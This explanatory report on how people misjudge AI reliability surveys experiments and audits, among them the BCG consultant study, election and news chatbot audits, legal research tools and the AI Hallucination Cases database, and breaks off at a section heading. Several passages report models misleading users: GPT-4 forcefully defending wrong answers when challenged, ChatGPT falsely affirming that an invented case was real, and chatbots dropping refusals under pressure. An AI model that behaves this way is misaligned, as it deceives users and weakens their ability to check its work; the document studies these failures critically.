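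Vafa and colleagues surveyed people to find out how they generalise. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those.

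People revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For random pairs of questions, the trained model predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colours was unlikely to affect expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower them.

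Using one answer to predict how a language model will do on another question can fail, even though it is a sensible way to judge a person. Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked one player through a series of position swaps in a soccer match, then failed on a nearly identical question about another player. It also calculated a quantity in economics correctly but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. In both cases, the right answer had made respondents more confident that the model would get the other question right.

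Vafa and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. They scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models, using 500 sampled pairs of questions. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, GPT-4 had the lowest score, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392.

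With that weighting, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt that a model would correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. On average, people would have been a little over 60% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed, and about as confident in the much weaker models on the questions they failed. The score doesn't account for how many questions each model fails, and GPT-4 fails fewer. The result is good evidence that people don't foresee particular failures, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would cause more harm in use than a weaker model.

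### Judging AI by what people find hard

People may make these mistakes partly because they expect AI to have trouble with the same things they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI* with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's human difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its failures were unrelated to human difficulty.

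Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems people find hard. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, they lowered their estimate of success by about 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. So they allowed for some difference between people and AI, but not enough. They also lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

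Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this habit leads to all-or-nothing decisions. Someone who sees AI outperform people on hard problems will infer that it is more capable and therefore better at easy ones too. To test this, they chose two sets of problems with the following success rates.

| | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that people find easy | 78% | 66% |
| Problems that people find hard | 23% | 66% |

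The best policy is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to ChatGPT. With ten problems of each type, this gives an average of 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 if ChatGPT does everything and 10.1 if people do everything.

Each participant made 60 practice choices, 30 for each of two colour-coded types of problem, and learned after each one whether the chosen person or AI had succeeded. Participants then set a policy for 20 more problems. For one group, the AI had a name and typed out its answers gradually, and the instructions described it as an active agent. For the other, the instructions called it a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms. In the group with the human-like AI, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave every problem to the AI. In the black-box group, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave every problem to the AI.

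Because participants were randomly assigned, the presentation probably caused the difference, but each group had fewer than 60 people, and the evidence for the rise in best choices is weak (p = 0.046). Chance may also explain many of the remaining mistakes. Suppose a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy problems to people and 15 to ChatGPT. The true success rates differ by 12 points, but the standard error of the observed difference would be about 16 points. ChatGPT would look at least as good as people about 30% of the time, even to someone with no preconceptions. Each would need about 110 attempts for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. Practice with feedback may therefore teach people where a model is weak, but 60 rounds are too few when the weakness is moderate.

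Other experiments have found similar shortcuts. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes "self-projection", people's tendency to predict an AI's choices from their own.

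Expecting human-like behaviour can also put people off a useful system. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Most of its answers are very useful, but it sometimes misunderstands the question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real examples of these errors. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to the subject of the question than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

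Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost 80% more confidence in Dewey's performance than those who saw the more understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a set of articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Fewer of them went on to use it, though this result involved only about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other.

### Whether easy questions are safe

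Human difficulty isn't always as poor a guide as it was in that mathematics test. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models generally made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on five types of task:

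- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling words
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming text, such as listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

For each type of task, the researchers chose a feature that tracks difficulty, such as the number of carries in an addition. They then surveyed people and used the results to convert this feature to the percentage of people expected to fail, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of about 18, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" about 50. Each question also appeared in 15 wordings.

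This range is much wider than in a school mathematics test, which may explain why human expectations were more useful. Almost anyone can guess that a model will add two-digit numbers better than hundred-digit ones. But these expectations didn't identify a difficulty level below which users could stop checking. Most models made errors on even the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level, after allowing for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. It came closest to a safe range in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

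The three city questions that Zhou and colleagues give as examples all have difficulties above 90, so even the easier questions of that type may have been hard for most people. The additions and short anagrams are better evidence that models fail where people expect them to succeed. The researchers describe how a model might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when given "3913 + 92 =". A user who had seen it add much longer numbers would have no reason to expect the failure.

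In a separate study, people saw questions with the models' answers and judged each answer correct, incorrect or avoidant (meaning the model hadn't really answered), or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct. They were reliable only on easy addition problems and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. They could tell which questions were hard, but weren't correspondingly more suspicious of the answers. Most of the participants weren't experts, so a chemist would probably catch more errors in chemistry than they did.

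### Whether newer models became less reliable

In the paper by Zhou and colleagues, later models gave more correct answers, and their answers changed less when the wording of a question changed. They became more reliable if reliability means consistently correct output, although the paper's title suggests that they got worse.

Zhou and colleagues define reliability differently. They consider a model reliable if people can predict its errors or if it avoids questions it can't answer. Early models often gave no answer, whereas later ones usually gave a plausible wrong one. The table uses invented figures to show how both descriptions can be true.

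| Per 100 questions | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Avoidant | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Correct or avoidant | 80 | 65 |
| Share of failures that are wrong answers | 25% | 88% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 50% | 63% |

The later model gives more wrong answers in total, and wrong answers make up a much larger share of its failures. But any answer it gives is more likely to be right. Which model is safer depends on whether users notice the errors and how much harm each error does.

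Much of the early models' avoidance consisted of text that didn't answer the question, because developers hadn't yet trained them to follow instructions, so it is little evidence of caution. More of the later models' avoidance consisted of replies like "I don't know", which Zhou and colleagues regard as an improvement. Irrelevant text mainly shows users that the system doesn't work, whereas after an "I don't know" they can tell that they need to look elsewhere for the answer.

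The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, so its trend ends with the 2023 version of GPT-4. Developers have since shown that the trend can reverse, and some of Google's 2026 models rarely guess at factual questions they can't answer. But models still have no completely safe range, and even the best models of late 2026 fail some items in Google's exam of easy questions.

### The consultants' experiment

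Professionals might be expected to catch more errors than the general public because they know their subject. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how well professionals work with an uneven model in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). One group of 385 developed a new shoe, from first ideas to a press release, in 18 short tasks. The other 373 advised a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in.

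The researchers tried out both assignments beforehand. They wanted GPT-4 to do the shoe tasks well from simple instructions but get the brand case wrong. The case came with a spreadsheet that seemed sufficient, but details in interviews changed the conclusion. According to BCG, the designers made the case complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

Within each part, consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training. They had good reason to try hard, because the best performers received recognition that could affect their bonuses and careers.

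| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, GPT-4 made the consultants about 25% faster and raised the quality of their work by about 32%. The graders didn't know who had used AI. Experienced footwear designers later graded the same work and found a larger improvement.

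On the brand case, 109 of 129 consultants (84.5%) were right without AI, compared with 159 of 244 (65.2%) with it, a fall of 19 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the relative fall is 23%, which is the figure BCG gives.

The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that access caused the fall. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, attributes the errors to over-reliance rather than ignorance, and the high score of the group without AI supports this. Nearly all the consultants who had GPT-4 used it, although they didn't have to. The researchers didn't ask the consultants to predict whether it would fail. They may have expected it to succeed, or expected to catch any mistakes.

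Still, about two thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand. If GPT-4 always gave the wrong answer, and the consultants who did not adopt it did as well as those without AI, the results would imply that about 23% adopted it.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the task. If only 40% of consultants could have solved the case alone, the same 23% adoption rate would have lowered accuracy by 9 points instead of 19. A single case represents all the work that GPT-4 did badly, and the designers chose it so that the model would fail, a limitation that Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that a model can lead skilled people into an error they would otherwise have avoided, but not how often this happens in ordinary consulting or how large the average loss is.

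BCG also found that consultants who changed GPT-4's drafts more on the shoe project tended to get lower grades. For every 10% increase in the difference from the draft, a consultant ranked about 17 percentile points lower. BCG concludes that people mistrust AI on tasks it does well and trust it on tasks it does badly. That may be right, but consultants chose how much to edit, and some may have edited more because they had received a poor draft.

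### Why a short training did not help

The training lasted about 30 minutes. Consultants learned good ways to use GPT-4, watched an example, and practised on a task they had already done without AI. Those assigned the brand case also saw GPT-4 fail at reasoning and were warned not to rely heavily on it for such problems. Even so, 60% of them chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 without training.

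The training may not have made the consultants worse. The 10.6-point difference has a p-value of about 0.08, and the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 22, though they make a large benefit very unlikely.

BCG suggests that the training may have made consultants overconfident in their ability to use the tool. Trained consultants finished the case about five minutes sooner than untrained ones, which fits this explanation. But the researchers didn't measure overconfidence directly, and people who had learned to use a tool well might also work faster.

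A general warning is also weak because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. The consultants knew that GPT-4 could fail at this kind of problem, but not whether it had failed this time. To find out, they had to compare its answer with the interviews, which meant doing much of the work themselves. More useful training might have taught them to solve the case before reading the model's answer, or to look in the interviews for facts that contradicted it.

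GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations more convincing. Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Without AI, right recommendations averaged 5.95 and wrong ones 5.3. GPT-4 raised the ratings of wrong recommendations by about 1.4 to 1.8 points, to roughly 7. On average, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored higher than right ones written without it, so a manager who judged the analysis by the writing would often have preferred the wrong one.

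### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

People could use a model's explanations to spot wrong answers if those answers came with visibly weaker explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can do this. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

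The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. Participants couldn't see those probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and questions | People's estimates | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
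| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject weren't clearly better at telling them apart.

In a second experiment, explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some answers came with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

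People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Someone who knew from experience that a model was right 80% of the time would have looked overconfident here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations raised trust, because each type of explanation appeared with the same range of questions.

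### Wording that matches the model's confidence

One remedy is to make the wording of an answer reflect the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure" strongly lowered people's trust. They then simulated this remedy by keeping only the responses from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, cautious when it was low and firm when it was high.

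People's estimates of accuracy became better calibrated, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. The evidence for better discrimination was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with Bayes factors above 100, and moderate for PaLM 2, with a Bayes factor of about 6. (A Bayes factor of 6 means that the data are six times as probable if there is a real difference as they are if there is none.)

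No participant used such a system from start to finish. People who did might learn over time that the phrases were informative and give them more weight. The remedy also backfires when a model is confident in a false answer, because the firm wording makes people trust the answer more.

The matched wording improved people's judgement of the model but not their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants usually lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

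An invented example shows when a model's warning is useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half right. It expresses doubt about 40 answers, of which 10 are right and 30 are wrong. If people replace those 40 answers with their own and are right a third of the time, they will get about 13 right, and the total will rise only from 50 to about 53. If they look up the correct answers instead, the total will rise to 80, so nearly all the benefit in this example comes from having another source of information.

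For the same reason, a link to a source can help only if the reader opens it and the source supports the answer. More links could raise trust in the same way as more words, so a good test would measure whether people reject more wrong answers, not only whether they trust the system more.

### Asking the model to check itself

People who doubt a model's answer often ask the model about it, which doesn't give them an independent check. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output during a problem-solving task. The harder they challenged its answers, the more forcefully it defended them, often without correcting its errors. The article recommends checking answers outside the chat and using separate AI systems to review them.

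Downes, a commentator, objects that GPT-4 is an old model and that a business case may not have a single correct answer. The first objection is reasonable, since newer models may respond differently when a user disagrees. The second is weaker if the problem was the brand case from the main experiment, because 84.5% of consultants working without AI chose the expected brand. Their agreement suggests that the evidence pointed clearly to one brand, though it doesn't prove that the answer was correct.

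A separate AI reviewer is a better check than the original chat only if it makes different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. The consultants had the interview notes, a more independent source that contained the details GPT-4 had missed.

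## Audits and records of models in use

Evidence about models in everyday use comes from audits and incident records. In an audit, testers give a product a known number of questions or tasks and grade the results, so they can calculate a failure rate. Incident records contain failures that somebody noticed and reported. They can show what goes wrong but not how often, because they don't count the uses that went well. Unlike most benchmarks, audits test a whole product, including the search engine, instructions and safeguards that a company adds to its model.

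### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit, commissioned an audit of seven AI products before the November 2026 elections. The testers asked about voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races, using the exact wording of common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have made someone miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

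Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. For the same voting questions, 32% of Spanish responses were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

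NPR covered the audit in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) and asked the companies to respond. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG did part of its research through an API, an interface for software developers. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

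In a different test, NPR reporters posed as New York voters and pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, in which the reporters sometimes said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave a list to at least some of the imaginary voters. OpenAI objected that the test set out to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a failure rate, but the test still shows that the refusals were unreliable, which a single prompt per chatbot would not have revealed.

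Other audits from 2026 also found many errors, but they counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined voting questions in September. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of more than 3,100 news questions that the company Forum AI published in May.

| Audit | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
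|---|---|---|
| IFPG, voting logistics | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD, voting | Could mislead a voter | 12% |
| ISD, voting | Accurate but missing important information | 16% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, elections | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Forum AI's two figures describe the same answers, so a headline could truthfully report a failure rate of 36% or 90%. Anyone comparing audits has to compare their definitions of failure first. In ISD's test, 64% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were accurate, specific and complete. The other 36% include answers whose only fault was leaving something out, so that figure isn't directly comparable to IFPG's similar rate of one in three.

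The audits' findings are more consistent on the gap between products. ISD rated 89% of GPT-5.5's answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Two of Muse Spark's answers gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Few audits report how well voters would do without a chatbot, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. On average, the chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". For questions about registration deadlines, the natural comparison is the election office's own website, which a chatbot can match but hardly improve on.

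### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of AI answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, opinion presented as fact, and views wrongly attributed to a broadcaster.

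They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37%. Nearly all of that difference came from sourcing. All four had significant accuracy errors at similar rates, from 18% to 22% of answers.

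The results also varied widely by question. The table leaves out sourcing problems.

| Question | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

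Each question had about 90 answers. If all 30 questions had been equally hard, with a failure rate of about 30%, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst. The observed gap was 39 points, so the questions differed in difficulty. No question had a failure rate close to 100%, but this isn't evidence against bimodal competence, because each rate is an average across four assistants and 14 languages. An assistant might fail the earthquake question every time in one language and never in another.

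Some of the worst errors were on easy questions whose answers had recently changed. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. Weeks later, Dutch journalists asked Copilot who the pope was. Its answer named Francis as pope and also gave the date of his death. A benchmark can't detect this kind of failure unless somebody keeps its answer key up to date.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. When Portuguese and Finnish journalists asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

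Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in the earlier study, in December 2024, to 37% of 237 about six months later. That drop is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the second round used different questions and tested free versions of some products that the BBC had previously tested in paid versions.

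Two features of the design may have raised the failure rate. Journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use material from their own organisation, which few ordinary users would do. This gave the assistants more chances to misattribute a claim. The graders also worked for broadcasters that are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. Many of the published errors are easy to verify, but a judgement such as "not enough context" is more open to disagreement.

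The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for products that are now well over a year old. Forum AI's test is more recent, but its questions and grading were too different for the two sets of results to show a trend.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers try to prevent errors by having the model search a legal database and answer from the documents it finds. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

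The three legal research tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Access to documents therefore helped, but not nearly enough to justify the term "hallucination-free", which some of the marketing used. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and complete. For Westlaw's tool the figure was 42%, and its hallucination rate was the highest of the three.

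Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, about as often as Lexis+ AI, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. At most 23% of its answers were therefore accurate, and at least four in ten of its complete answers were hallucinations.

An answer can cite a real case and still misstate the law. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although in 2022 the Supreme Court had overruled the decision behind it. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed the error. Some questions contained a false premise. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI supplied a reason, although she had joined the majority.

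Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, since Practical Law is a collection of practical guides and not a tool for researching case law. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool, which they added after later obtaining access. Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. LexisNexis said it had promised that each linked citation would lead to a real document, not that the answer would be correct.

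Thomson Reuters' accuracy figure of 90% and the researchers' 42% could both be right. Suppose a tool is 95% accurate on routine questions and 40% accurate on hard ones. It would score 90% if one question in eleven were hard, and 42% if nearly all were. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included difficult questions, so their figures don't measure the error rate in an ordinary law firm. But outsiders couldn't check the company's figure, and a lawyer may use such a tool mainly when a question is hard. The tests date from 2024, and the products have since changed.

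### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects from freelancers, including animations, building plans, games and data dashboards. The projects had taken about 29 hours each on average. An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

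In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of the 240. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in November 2026. The standard error of the later figure is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the rise. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

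The agents' few early successes were mostly in separating a singer's voice from the music, creating sound effects, making advertising images and logos, writing reports, and programming interactive charts. They did badly on most other projects, especially those that required careful visual checking or several files that agreed with one another.

Mazeika and colleagues also classified the failures of the 2025 agents. A project could have more than one fault.

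| Fault | Share of failed projects |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work, such as a video cut short | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

A client can spot an empty file at once but takes longer to notice that a building plan differs slightly from their sketch. As agents improve, more of their failures may be subtle ones like the second. The client's checking time would then become a larger part of the cost of using an agent.

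The test is strict because it compares agents only with professionals who completed the job, not with freelancers who missed the deadline or handed in poor work. It is lenient because it leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which may be harder for an agent. The index is closer to a real workload than most benchmarks, but completing 41.3% of its projects doesn't mean an agent could complete 41.3% of all freelance work. The index also doesn't show whether an agent that completed a project once would do so again.

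### Success as the model judges it

Only the companies that run AI systems can see what millions of people ask of those systems, and their records show how the requests change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of the American ones were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. Such a shift in requests can change a product's average error rate even if the product stays the same.

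Usage records rarely show whether an answer was right, so Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026 had Claude read samples of conversations and estimate whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. For work sent through the API, estimated success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. The trend crossed 50% at about three and a half hours. In the Claude app, it would have crossed 50% at about 19 hours.

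Differences in how people use the app and the API could explain the app's advantage on long tasks, even if the same model is no better at them there. In the app, people can divide a job into parts and correct mistakes along the way, whereas many API requests are automated and get one attempt. People also choose which tasks to give the model. Someone who has seen Claude fail at a type of long task may stop asking for it, so the data would not include the failures that would have followed.

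A more basic weakness is that the model evaluates its own success. Its evaluation is based only on the conversation, so it can't account for a program that crashed the next day or a report that the client rejected. The model may also miss errors for the same reason it made them. If Claude gave an outdated registration deadline and the user said thanks, the conversation would look like a success.

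Such mistakes can hide part of the decline on harder tasks. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The measured rate is then

sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Suppose the judge passes 95% of successes (s) and 40% of failures (f). A true success rate of 60% on short tasks would be measured as 73%, and a true rate of 30% on long tasks as 56.5%, so a fall of 30 points would appear as 16.5. If failures are harder to notice on long tasks, f rises with length and the measured fall is smaller still. Anthropic's finding that success declines with task length is believable, but the true length at which success reaches 50% could be far from the reported one. Checking a random sample of tasks with the people who requested them would give estimates of s and f.

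### Court filings with invented citations

The best-known record of AI failures in professional work is the *AI Hallucination Cases* database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on invented material from an AI system. Most cases involve citations of decisions that don't exist. Others involve false quotations or real decisions that don't support the argument. The database had more than 600 cases by the end of 2025. Charlotin said that year that new cases had risen from about two a week to two or three a day.

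An early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows how an invented citation can pass a check. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six nonexistent decisions. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. A search of one of those databases would have shown within minutes that the case did not exist. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

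In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case, a lawyer used several AI tools, including some made for lawyers, to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm. They put the material into a brief without knowing where it had come from, and neither firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions didn't exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him, until he looked up the decisions. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

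An invented citation has a case name, a volume and a page number, just like a real one, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the text alone. A senior lawyer who reviews the argument but assumes a junior colleague has looked up the cases will approve invented citations along with real ones.

The database can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The number of recorded cases is the product of three quantities:

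recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share that a judge notices and mentions.

Six hundred cases could come from 100,000 filings if 0.6% contained invented material and judges caught every instance, or from 10 million filings if 0.06% did and judges caught one in ten. These error rates differ by a factor of ten, and readers can't tell from the database which is closer to the truth.

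Growth in the number of cases is just as hard to interpret. If better tools and more careful users halved the share of filings with invented material while use tripled, the count would still rise by 50%. Judges who have read about earlier cases look for the problem, which would also raise the count. Readers cannot use the database to rank products either, since the most popular tool may appear most often simply because more people use it.

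Researchers could estimate an error rate by drawing, say, 2,000 court filings at random and looking up every citation. This would be an audit rather than an incident record, but it would measure errors in all filings unless filers also disclosed whether they had used AI. The database is useful even without a rate because it documents how an error gets past several professionals. Benchmarks test only the model's answer, so they can't show that a second law firm would trust the first firm's work.

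### Why the cause is often unclear

Products in the field differ in more ways than the paired tasks in a controlled experiment. Claude's high error rate on voting questions could reflect the model, the pages its search found, the instructions it received or the way the testers connected to it. Whatever the cause, the audit is good evidence that voters needed to check the answers, but it doesn't establish that Claude's underlying model is less accurate about elections than ChatGPT's.

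Sometimes a cited source helps explain an error. In the EBU audit, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way on the basis of a BBC article from 2006. The information was real but almost 20 years old, so either the search had found a poor source or the model had ignored its date. Gemini's error arose in its use of a suitable source. It cited a White House page that explained American tariffs as a punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking, but wrote that the tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items".

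In other cases, even a model that summarised its source perfectly would mislead the reader, because the source is wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots prepared guides for addresses in every American county. Many of the errors in the more than 3,000 guides came from websites that contained false information and appeared to have been written with AI.

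Auditors can separate some of these causes by saving the pages that a product cites and giving the model a correct page with the same question. If the error disappears, the search probably caused it. If the error remains, the model probably misread the page or relied on what it had learned in training instead. This works best when the testers act quickly, because products change during an audit. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that official voting information was available directly in ChatGPT, and Anthropic also updated Claude's default instructions before the election. An October average may therefore combine answers from two versions of a product, one of which voters could no longer use by Election Day.

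## Methods for finding the limits before deployment

Auditors usually find a system's weak points after people have begun to rely on it. A company can look for them earlier by rating tasks and models on the same scales, so that results on old tasks help predict results on new ones. It can also test the system on a sample of the real work it will receive. The scales help the company choose a model, but it needs the sample to estimate how often the system will fail.

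### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

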